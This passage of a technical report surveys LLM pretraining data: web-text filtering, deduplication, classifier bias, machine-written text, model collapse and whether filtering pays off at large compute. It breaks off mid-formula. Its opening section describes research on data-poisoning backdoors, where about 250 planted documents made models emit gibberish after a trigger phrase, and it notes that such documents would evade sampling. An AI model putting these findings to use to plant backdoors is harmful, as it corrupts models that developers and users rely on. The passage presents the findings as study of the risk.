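Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training text. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. The planted behaviour was harmless. The models wrote gibberish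 after a certain phrase and otherwise behaved normally.

With 100 planted documents, the backdoor did not work reliably in any model. With 250, it worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The planted documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the number of planted documents still mattered far more than their share of the training text.

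If an attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the training text, larger datasets would be harder to attack. At 0.0035% of the text, an attacker would need about 690,000 documents of the same length to affect a collection as large as DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens. If the number of documents needed stays constant, 250 might be enough, and collecting more text gives a developer no protection. Nobody has tested this at anything like that scale.

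Reading a sample of the documents would not help much either. If 250 planted documents were in a collection the size of C4, which has 365 million, people who read 100,000 documents chosen at random would have a 93% chance of missing all 250.

The number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training text, whereas the reverse seems true of stereotypes. This is probably because a rare phrase may occur almost nowhere except in the planted documents, so the model rarely learns anything different about it from ordinary text, while fair sentences compete directly with prejudiced ones. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the additional ordinary text in their training data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger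 ones learned harmful behaviour from less exposure.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The study doesn't test how hard it is to get planted pages into a training set, because the researchers put the documents there themselves instead of relying on a crawler to find them and a filter to let them through. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting documents into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed, and that a backdoor would also have to survive post-training. Earlier work found that more complex behaviours were harder to plant than gibberish. The result is strong evidence against relying on dilution, but it doesn't show how often an attack on a real developer would succeed.

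### Machine-written text

Software-generated text can enter a model without an attack. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of the usable pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls since 2019 and ran them through software that looks for signs of AI writing. They used pages older than ChatGPT to estimate how often the software wrongly flags human writing, and collections of known origin to estimate how often it misses AI text.

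The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. It was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was 12% on the sites ranked highest by incoming links, 27.5% on the most obscure sites, and about 6% on US government and university sites.

These figures cover pages of any age in the crawl. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, 35% showed signs of AI writing, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. Many pages carry no date and may differ from those that do, so 35% is only a rough estimate for new pages in general.

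The 35% comes from Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), which found signs of AI writing on only 10% of all English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English a month later was more than three times as high, even though both studies used the same archive and had one detector in common. Pew did not correct for the detector's errors and counted only pages that AI had written or substantially edited. These differences probably explain some of the gap. Both studies found that the share is rising, but its size remains quite uncertain.

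*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) recounts that in 2023 a team led by Ilia Shumailov introduced the term "model collapse" and warned that repeatedly training models only on the output of earlier ones eventually ruins them. A version of the team's work appeared in *Nature* in 2024.

Rare text tends to disappear first. Suppose 1% of human writers continue a certain opening in an unusual way, and a model has learned this perfectly. A sample of 100 continuations from that model has a 37% chance of containing no unusual continuation. If the next model learns exactly the proportions in such a sample, it gives the unusual continuation a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can recover it. Obscure facts and minority dialects are therefore at particular risk.

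*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that developers can avoid model collapse by keeping the human text and adding machine text to it. A simple example shows why keeping the old data helps. Suppose a "model" estimates the average height of a population from 1,000 measurements, then generates 1,000 artificial measurements around its estimate for the next model to learn from. If each model uses only the newest measurements, every generation adds the same amount of random error, so the variance of the tenth estimate is ten times that of the first.

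Now let each model average all the measurements so far. The newest batch is only 1/k of the data in generation k, so its random error adds only 1/k² as much variance. The total, relative to the first estimate, is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

This is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, the limit that gives the 2024 paper on avoiding collapse its title. The error stays bounded even though the share of real measurements keeps falling towards zero. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) makes the same point about text.

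*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) disagrees, arguing that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the machine-made share becomes negligible. Much of the dispute comes from different standards of comparison. That paper compares a model trained on a mixture with one trained on the same amount of real data, whereas the more optimistic studies test whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. Both sides are right in the height example, where the tenth estimate is only slightly worse than the first, but 10,000 real measurements would have given a variance more than 15 times lower.

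The web looks more like the case where text accumulates. Older pages stay online, Common Crawl keeps its earlier crawls, and people continue to write. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that newly collected real data also prevents collapse if it has enough weight in training. People also often select or correct machine text before publishing it, which these simple models leave out. Complete collapse therefore seems unlikely while developers keep using human text.

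A gradual loss of value is more plausible. If a model invents a birthday and someone publishes it, the next crawl will include one more false claim. If machine-written pages mostly restate what is already in the archive, the amount of useful new text grows more slowly than the number of tokens.

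## How do automatic filters work, and what do they get wrong?

Developers clean web text almost entirely with software. A modern pipeline puts each page through a series of tests that take little compute, and only a small part of a crawl passes them all. The tests remove a great deal of junk, but they also remove good text, and more of it from some groups of people than from others.

### From web page to training text

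Common Crawl stores a gardening blog's page on pruning roses as HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page. The pipeline first has to extract the article without the menu, cookie notice and adverts. Minhas and Nigam (2026), in *Pulpie*, found that about 70% of the blocks on a typical page were such clutter. Many pages contain little else. Visokay and colleagues could extract at least 500 characters of text from only 58% of the 194.9 billion page copies in the archive.

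Extraction has to be cheap at this scale. Minhas and Nigam, whose company builds extraction models, estimate that cleaning a billion pages costs $7,900 with their own small model and $159,000 with the leading alternative. At those rates, cleaning the 2.2 billion pages of the November 2026 crawl would cost about $17,000 and $350,000, respectively.

Next, a small classifier estimates the probability that the text is in English, and the filter keeps the page only if that probability is high enough. It discards even a good French page about roses, unless the developer runs a separate pipeline for French.

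The next rules check the form of the text. A repetition filter, which DeepMind developed for Gopher, rejects a page if too many of its lines, paragraphs or short runs of words are duplicates. A shop page that lists 80 roses with the same three lines under each would probably fail. A stop-word rule requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight very common ones: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Almost any paragraph of English prose passes, but a list of part numbers doesn't.

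*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* measured how much text such filters keep from a random sample of about 670 million tokens of raw crawl. It also tested the full sets of filters behind two public datasets, RefinedWeb (2023) and DCLM-Baseline. DCLM-Baseline comes from DataComp for Language Models, a project that lets researchers compare filters on the same pool of text.

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
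|---|---|
| English check alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb: these three and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb's rules, deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The filters remove much of the same text. If the first three worked independently, together they would leave about 6% of the tokens, but RefinedWeb uses all three plus others and still leaves 13%. The English check removes more than any other filter, so much of what an English pipeline discards is probably ordinary writing in other languages.

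The check is about as strict on newer crawls. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), 24.3% of raw pages passed it. Of those that passed, 46.8% survived C4's rules and 33.2% survived the filters of FineWeb, a larger and more recent dataset. These are percentages of pages, not tokens.

Suppose the rose article has passed the filters so far, but another site has copied it and added a new introduction. Deduplication software has to find such pairs among billions of documents without comparing every document with every other. It usually uses MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping runs of words, assigns each distinct run a pseudo-random number, and keeps only the smallest number in each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined.

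One such number says little, so the software repeats the process with many different assignments. The team behind *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French and English language models, used runs of 13 words and 16 groups of 8 numbers. Two documents count as near-duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁶

This is about 95% for documents with s = 0.8 and 6% for documents with s = 0.5. The team had already used rules to cut its French web text from 5.8 trillion to 3.5 trillion tokens, and deduplication cut it to 822 billion.

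Last, the quality classifier scores each remaining page, and the pipeline keeps the highest-scoring pages. In the sample above, deduplication and the classifier together kept about one in six of the tokens that had passed RefinedWeb's rules.

### What the classifier counts as quality

No one tells the classifier what makes a page good. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study by researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford, describe the usual recipe:

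1. Choose a small reference set of documents that seem good.
2. Take the same number of ordinary web pages, and convert every document in both groups into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Their version uses 384 numbers.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell from the embedding which group a document came from.
4. Score every page in the crawl by the probability that it belongs to the reference set, and keep the top 10%, say.

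If h(x) is how common a type of text is in the reference set and w(x) is how common it is on the web, a perfect classifier gives it the score

s(x) = h(x) / (h(x) + w(x))

Suppose step-by-step explanations make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The classifier scores them 0.95. If news reports make up 10% of both, it scores them only 0.5, even though the reference set contains five times as many news reports as explanations. A text's score therefore depends on how rare its kind is on the web as well as how common it is in the reference set.

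DCLM's reference set consists of machine-written instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Reddit votes therefore indirectly influence which text the filter keeps, as they do with GPT-3's filter.

FineWeb-Edu used a large language model to rate a sample of pages for their educational value to schoolchildren, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. Gaperon did the same with a broader definition of quality that included accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness. It used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to rate 500,000 documents as low, medium or high, then trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings.

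The small model needed only about 2,800 hours of processor time to rate 6.5 billion English documents, partly because it read no more than the first 512 tokens of each. On 10,000 test documents it agreed with the large model 81% of the time, and it rarely confused the best with the worst. But the large model had given a lower rating to about a quarter of the documents that the small one rated high. Neither rating is a fact-check, because a model that sees only the page can judge its accuracy only against what the model has already learned.

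In the Google study *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) filter without the small classifier. They sort documents into a tree of clusters by similarity and have a large model rate a random sample from each cluster. They keep the whole cluster if nearly all the sampled documents are good and discard it if nearly all are bad. Otherwise they split the cluster and sample its parts.

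They also prove a limit on how much good text this throws away. If the method discards clusters in which at most a share α of the sample is good, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

share of good documents among those discarded ≤ α + √(ln(1.3K/δ) / N)

K is the number of final clusters and N is the number of documents rated in each. With α = 20%, 1,000 clusters, 1,000 ratings in each and δ = 5%, the limit is about 30%. This takes at most 2 million ratings, however many documents there are. The number of clusters stays small only if good and bad documents mostly fall into different clusters. The large model's ratings still determine which documents count as good.

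### How much filtering helps

At a fixed and fairly small training budget, filtering clearly raises test scores. DatologyAI trained models on 180 billion tokens from each of several datasets. Average accuracy was 52.0% for the lightly filtered RedPajama, 54.4% for FineWeb-Edu and 56.1% for DCLM. DatologyAI's own dataset scored highest, at 60.5%. The company sells data curation and had no obvious reason to inflate its competitors' scores, so its own result calls for more caution than the others.

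In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Replacing the oldest data with the newest helped as much as using 12 times more computing, while switching to the newest model designs helped as much as using 3.7 times more. Filtering explains only part of the gain from data, because the datasets' makers also collected and extracted the text differently. The largest training runs used about 30,000 times less computing than GPT-3, so the results don't show how far these gains last in much larger runs.

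These gains require discarding a lot of text. *Nemotron-CC*, by Su, Kong and colleagues, points out that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM remove about 90% of their data, which leaves too little for long training runs such as Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens. The Nemotron-CC dataset combines several classifiers, relies less on hand-written rules, and adds text that a language model has rephrased. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, models trained on the full dataset match those trained on DCLM on MMLU, and the dataset contains four times as many unique tokens of real web text. Models trained on its best part score 5.6 points higher than those trained on DCLM.

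The choice of classifier matters too. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) compares 77 pairs of similar models, one trained on DCLM and the other on FineWeb-Edu. It reports that in every pair, the DCLM model was better at predicting a broad range of texts. The models in each pair differed slightly in size and amount of training, but a result this consistent suggests that selecting for educational prose, as FineWeb-Edu does, makes a model worse at predicting other kinds.

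### Sorting instead of discarding

Some recent pipelines keep most of the text and vary how often a model trains on different parts of it. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project that trains language models, prepared the text for its latest large run. Marin started with 152 open datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Other organisations had already processed most of this text, so the amount Marin removed is a poor measure of how much of the original crawls survived.

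Deduplication across all the datasets removed 2.13 trillion tokens. The team then deleted every document that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark, which removed another 13.66 billion tokens. Software sorted the rest into 40 topics and five levels of quality, with separate standards for prose, code and mathematics so that code isn't marked down for not reading like prose.

This produced 200 groups. To decide how often to draw from each, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts benchmark scores from the proportions. Lower-quality text stays in the mixture because, as Held writes, much of the text a model is given in use will also be messy. People still choose what the formula is used to improve, in this case benchmark scores.

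### Having a language model clean the page

A page that fails a filter may still contain something useful. *Recycling the Web* (2025) notes that developers sometimes discard up to 99% of a crawl, and proposes having a language model rewrite the rejected pages. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) replaces both extraction and filtering with a language model. The model receives a page's HTML and a written description of useful training text, then either turns the page into such text or discards it.

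From the same pool of web pages, this produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's filters and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Models with 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters then learned from the results. Liang measured them in bits per byte, which is the loss per byte of text instead of per token:

bits per byte = L / (b · ln 2)

L is the average loss per token and b is the average number of bytes in a token. At four bytes per token, a loss of 2.0 is about 0.72 bits per byte. Bits per byte allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Models trained on the new text scored up to 12.9% lower than those trained on the two comparison datasets.

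Running a large language model over the whole web would be very expensive, so Liang trained a chain of three small models to copy it. The chain matched 94.6% of the large model's decisions about which pages to keep. Surprisingly, text the small models selected lowered the best results by another 5.3 to 9.1% for the two larger model sizes. Liang used the chain to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

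A language model that rewrites web pages is less likely to add falsehoods when it stays close to the original, so cleaning up a page is safer than turning it into a tutorial. *Rewriting Scaling Laws* gives examples of models with up to 3 billion parameters turning web pages into tutorials, maths exercises and lists of questions and answers. Some results contained arithmetic mistakes or invented details, and one contradicted the biology text it came from. A language model that decides which pages are suitable may also have biases of its own, including against dialect.

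### Who loses text to the filters

The word list used to filter obscene pages out of C4 originally served to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this filter and found that it had removed 30 million documents (8% of the total) and 42 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages were therefore on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. This is probably because a single listed word is enough to remove a page, and a long document, such as a novel or a court judgment, has more chances to contain one.

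In a sample of 100,000 documents that the list removed, only about 31% belonged to clusters that were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. In a test described in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the list rejected about half the pages of one collection because they discussed sexual selection, a topic in evolutionary biology.

Dodge and colleagues also measured whether the rule singled out particular groups. For each of 22 sets of words about identity, they calculated

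log [ p(mentioned and removed) / (p(mentioned) · p(removed)) ]

which is positive if documents with those words disappear more often than chance would predict. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian" and "gay", had the highest values. When the researchers read 50 of the removed documents, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removals were therefore what C4's makers had intended, but a large minority were not. The list also removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English.

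Classifiers can do the same without any list. Gururangan and colleagues (2022) imitated the filter that OpenAI built for GPT-3 and applied it to American school newspapers. The filter favoured writing by pupils in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. There is a similar pattern in the datasets that Deas and colleagues searched for African American English. The dialect's share of documents was nearly 80 times lower in FineWeb-Edu than in C4. That comparison doesn't isolate the classifier's effect, because the two datasets also differ in other ways.

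OpenAI found such an effect in its work on images, where it could compare the same data before and after filtering. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company wanted to keep violent and sexual pictures out of the training data of DALL·E 2, an image generator. OpenAI set its filters to miss as few of these pictures as possible. They removed about 5% of the data, and most of what they removed broke no rules.

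After filtering, the word "woman" became 14% less common in the captions, and "man" 6% less common. The average effect looks modest, since an even split between the two words would have become about 48 to 52. The effect on the prompt "a ceo" was evidently much larger. An earlier model trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women for this prompt, and a version trained on filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised ways more often than men, and that the filters themselves might be biased.

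The company corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered data and not the filtered data, then used the weight

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data counts four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" came within about 1% of their original values. Weighting can restore the proportions of broad groups, but not the content of the removed images. OpenAI made the filters less strict for the next version of the generator. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this provided more training data and reduced the bias against images of women.

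Filters can also remove specialised knowledge. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), which describes a system that handles text and images, reports that standard quality filters discard the little-seen pages where rare facts concentrate. If so, filtering increases the number of facts, such as people's birthdays, that a model sees once or never. To compensate, the developers made 3 billion tokens of new text about rare facts. The AI company Reflection used separate methods for science, maths and code to preserve valuable text in those fields, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

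### Better scores without better text

Developers usually judge a filter by training models on its output and comparing their benchmark scores. Nait Saada and colleagues found that these scores can rise while a model gets worse at predicting the text that the filter treats as good.

Researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring shares of a web collection. With most reference sets, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the share shrank. The models' loss on the reference set first fell and then rose. For two of the reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference documents worse than a model trained on the whole collection.

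This can happen because the scoring formula gives higher scores to text that is unlike the web, so a strict filter selects pages that resemble only part of the reference set. The researchers divided one reference set into ten parts by score. As they made the filter stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The high-scoring parts were also the most similar to the benchmark questions.

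Text selected this way can even train a better model than the reference set itself. In another experiment, the researchers used one classifier to choose the best 20% of the web collection, and a model trained on this text reached 50.1%. They then used the same text as the reference set for a second classifier. A model trained on the 1% of pages that this classifier scored highest reached 53.8%. They conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text, and that the score reflects style and subject more than general quality.

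Text may have the style and subject a filter looks for and still be meaningless. Some website owners set up "tarpits", which feed crawlers endless nonsense. One type uses a Markov chain, which picks each word based on the few words before it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that 99.6% of pages of this type passed the English check, and that DCLM's classifier then accepted them about as often as ordinary English pages. Overall, they were more likely than a random page from the crawl to end up in the training text.

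A filter that favours pages resembling benchmark questions will also favour pages that contain the questions themselves. Gaperon tested this by hiding 35 questions with their answers among 99,965 ordinary web documents and having four classifiers rank them. DCLM's classifier placed every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. A pipeline that keeps only the top 5% would therefore make a leaked question about 20 times as common in the training text as it was in the crawl. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions highly. Gaperon's own classifier did not, probably because its ratings didn't reward an educational or question-and-answer style.

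Real training data shows signs of this. The team found the exact wording of 24% of MMLU's questions in the training text of OLMo 2, which includes DCLM's data, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Some of these matches mean little, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear anywhere. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest, but so did one of Gaperon's models, which was trained on different data. The matched questions may be easier, or copies of them may be common across the web.

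Gaperon's models did rather poorly on benchmarks. But when a language model judged how well systems continued ordinary texts, the versions trained mainly on Gaperon's filtered text tended to beat models of similar size in both French and English. The team warns that other training choices may have lowered the benchmark scores.

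## Does filtering still help when computing power is plentiful?

Strict filters work well when a developer has far more text than computing power, because every page of spam left in takes the place of a better page. When Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models on 172 billion tokens under these conditions, they got the usual result that filtered text did significantly better on eight common tests than randomly chosen text.

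A developer with computing power to spare may use up all the text that passes the filter, and then has to repeat that text or let in some of what the filter rejected. Strict filtering can also do harm even when text doesn't run out. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* reported in 2021 that it made a GPT-like model worse on a range of tests, perhaps because a very strict filter selects text for a high score at the expense of the quality the score is meant to measure.

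Some filtering probably still helps in today's largest training runs, but the best filter gets looser as runs grow. In small experiments with nearly unlimited computing power, using no filter worked best.

### Raw crawl against five filters

The most direct test is *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, published in May 2026 by Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University. They asked how low the loss can go with a given body of text T if computing is no object:

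L\*(T) = min L(T, N, D), taken over all N and D

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, but D now counts repeats. Finding this minimum for the whole of Common Crawl would take too much compute, so the researchers drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens of raw crawl and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters.

On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions, made using the English check, the repetition rule, the stop-word rule, and the full sets of filters behind RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline. They kept doubling the length of training until the loss stopped improving much or they ran out of computing power.

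Loss was measured on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written texts. All three consist of fairly clean English, while nearly three quarters of the raw crawl's tokens fail the English check, so the crawl had no advantage from resembling the test data.

Models with 15 million parameters trained on raw text never caught up with those trained on RefinedWeb or on text filtered by any of the three single rules, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the sample. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on raw text overtook those trained on all five filtered datasets, and larger models did so earlier. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on raw text reached the lowest loss, 3.37, and larger models might have gone lower. As computing increased, raw text went from the worst of the six datasets to the best. Results on three question-answering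 tests were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

Repetition explains much of this. RefinedWeb's filters keep about 87 million of the raw sample's 670 million tokens, so after 11 billion tokens of training, a model has gone through the raw sample 16 times and the filtered text about 126 times. At some point, repeating the better text helps less than adding worse text.

DCLM-Baseline was at the greatest disadvantage because it keeps only about 14 million tokens of this sample. Mohri and colleagues therefore also tested it with 100 million tokens, the amount it would normally keep from nearly 5 billion tokens of raw crawl. Large models with enough training still did better when trained on the raw sample.

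### Random strings and shuffled words

To test how bad text can get before it does lasting harm, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of artificial junk to the raw sample. For the first, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random. For the second, they took new pages from the crawl and shuffled the words within each page. At most, they added eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

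The smallest model did worse with any amount of shuffled text, but the gap closed in larger models. At 330 million parameters, every dataset with shuffled pages beat the plain sample after about 11 billion tokens of training, except the most extreme one, which was still improving when training stopped. Random strings did not help in the same way, but their harm also shrank as models grew.

Shuffled pages can help a model that is short of text because they still show which words occur together. For example, a scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still has "France" near "Paris".

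The benefit disappeared for the first token of a document. At that point the model has no context to distinguish an ordered page from a shuffled one, so the shuffled pages distort its prediction, but a few tokens later it has enough context. This matters little in practice, since people rarely use a language model to predict the first word of a page, but it is a good clue to how the larger models handle junk.

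### Why size helps a model absorb junk

Mohri and colleagues suspect that a large model can handle junk in parts of its network that don't interfere with the parts for good text, while a small model has to use the same parts for both. They prove a version of this for a much simpler model, which predicts an output by multiplying its input by a matrix. The matrix's rank r, the number of independent patterns it can hold, represents model size.

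The data come from several tasks with one pattern each. The inputs of different tasks don't overlap, so it is always possible to tell them apart. The lowest achievable error is

error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ᵨ + noise

The σ² values, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much each pattern contributes, and ρ is the number of patterns. A model of rank r learns the r patterns that contribute most and misses the rest.

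Suppose that 80% of the data is spam and 20% is recipes, and that the two patterns are equally strong and have nothing in common. Their σ² values are then 0.8 and 0.2. A model of rank 1 learns only the spam, since that reduces the error most. Removing the spam would let it learn the recipes. A model of rank 2 learns both, and the spam doesn't make it worse at recipes.

This proof is about a linear model with unlimited data, so it is only an analogy for real networks. But it matches the experimental results, and it is consistent with a 2024 study by Allen-Zhu and Li, which Mohri and colleagues cite, where junk data significantly reduced how much knowledge models of a given size could store.

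The argument depends on the model being able to use context to tell good text from bad. It can easily recognise a page of random strings, but not a well-written page that contains a false claim.

### When raw crawl might win at full scale

Raw text needed more training to outperform RefinedWeb when the samples were larger. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it took roughly one pass through the sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through the sample of 2 billion and ten passes through the sample of 10 billion. A sample 15 times as large therefore required about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. For a model with 80 million parameters, raw text outperformed RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but never on the largest.

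Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from these results to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, roughly everything in Common Crawl before 2023. They made one estimate assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and another assuming four epochs. In both estimates, raw text starts to outperform RefinedWeb near 10³⁰ FLOPs.

That is 2,000 times the compute of the largest known pretraining runs, which they put at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs based on a 2025 source. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030. If pretraining compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a 2,000-fold increase would take about five and a half years.

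The models would be enormous. At 10³⁰ FLOPs, training on 600 tokens per parameter means a model with about 17 trillion parameters, all active for every token, and about 40 passes through the pool. With the same compute but only four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4 has 49 billion active parameters.

The extrapolation is also very long, since the whole pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample. Both fitted lines match the measured points closely (R² above 0.99), but this doesn't show that the trend continues so far beyond them. Loss on new text sometimes rose again after very many epochs, which could prevent a crossing altogether.

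Several features of the real web were missing or rare in the samples:

- Duplicates. The smallest sample contains about one in 360,000 of the pool's tokens, so a page with 10,000 copies in the pool would probably not appear in it even once. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their general conclusions, but earlier experiments found that repeating a small part of the data many times does harm. Their results are a poor reason to stop deduplicating.
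- AI-written text. The pool ends before 2023, so it probably contains little of it. By Visokay and colleagues' estimate, about a quarter of the usable pages in the August 2026 crawl contained some.
- Current designs and methods. None of the models used a mixture-of-experts design, which may be less stable when trained on junk. Nor did anyone post-train the models, give better text more weight or add synthetic text, which could postpone the crossing by providing more good tokens.

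### How much text to keep

Developers with more computing power can loosen today's strict filters instead of dropping them altogether. In 2024, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*) criticised setting a filter's threshold without regard to how much computing the training run will use. They proposed estimating how useful each quality level of the data will be at a given computing budget, then choosing the threshold from those estimates. Their evidence came from models that match images with captions, for which looser filters worked better at larger budgets.

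Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, found the same pattern in language models. Their filter ranks web pages by similarity to practice questions from benchmarks. They trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the text, measured in tokens, and fitted a formula for the best share to keep. For DCLM-RefinedWeb, a pool of 24 trillion tokens, it is

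F = 0.006 · C^0.14

where F is a percentage and C is the training computation in FLOPs. For a run of 10²³ FLOPs, C^0.14 is about 1,660, so F is about 10%. For Nemotron-CC, the exponent is larger and the constant smaller: F = 0.00004 · C^0.25. The two formulas give quite different advice for large runs:

| Training computation (FLOPs) | Best share of DCLM-RefinedWeb | Best share of Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|
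| 10²¹ | 5% | 7% |
| 10²³ | 10% | 22% |
| 10²⁵ | 19% | 71% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 33% | 100% |

The fits are based on models that each used less than 10²² FLOPs, so every row after the first is an extrapolation. Mizrahi and colleagues warn that a different kind of curve might fit better where the share approaches 100%.

Both pools had also already been filtered. The rules used to produce DCLM-RefinedWeb keep about 13% of raw crawl, so 10% of the pool is about 1.3% of the original tokens, and 19% is about 2.5%. Nemotron-CC is also deduplicated, and almost a third of its tokens are text that a language model rephrased. A developer who uses all of Nemotron-CC is still relying heavily on filtering.

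The first formula reaches 100% at about 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOPs, close to the crossing point that Mohri and colleagues projected. The match is probably a coincidence. At 100%, the developer keeps all of an already filtered pool, while at the crossing point the developer keeps all of the raw crawl. The reasons for loosening the filter also differ. Raw text gave better results in the Stanford experiments when better text had been repeated too often, whereas Mizrahi and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply. Larger models apparently benefit from more varied text even before good text runs out.

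A shortage of good text is another reason to loosen the filter as computing power grows. In these experiments, the lowest loss for a given amount of computing came at around 11 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs trains on about 4.3 trillion tokens, which the best 19% of DCLM-RefinedWeb would just cover. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs needs about 30 trillion, but the best 33% contains only about 8 trillion. The developer would have to train on that text nearly four times or loosen the filter beyond what the formula recommends. Mohri and colleagues cite a finding from *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* by Fang, Pouransari and colleagues that repeated good text can beat a larger, loosely filtered collection when computing is limited.

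When Mizrahi and colleagues kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and added training tokens, the best share of Nemotron-CC to keep rose much more slowly than it does when the extra computing goes into a larger model. At 1,040 tokens per parameter, the median Huang and colleagues found for models of this size, the best share would be about 12%. A company that overtrains a small model should therefore filter more strictly than one that puts the same computing into a large model. Likewise, the smallest model in the Stanford experiments could not make good use of raw text however long it trained.

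### A better model or the same model sooner

For a given amount of compute, a filter can raise scores by letting the model reach a level it could never reach on unfiltered text, or only by getting it to the same level sooner. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first effect advancement and the second acceleration. Only the gain from advancement lasts as compute grows.

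When computing power is plentiful, filtering can improve a model only if the training text and the target have different distributions. The target is whatever the developer ultimately wants the model to do well on. If the two distributions are the same, the model with the lowest possible loss on one also has the lowest possible loss on the other. Given enough text and training, unfiltered data leads to that model, so no selection can improve on it. If the distributions differ, filtering can bring them closer, though it won't always succeed.

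To estimate the difference before paying for any filtering, they train a model on the uncurated text and compare two losses. In the simplest case,

Δ = |(L_target − L_train) − (L′_target − L′_train)|

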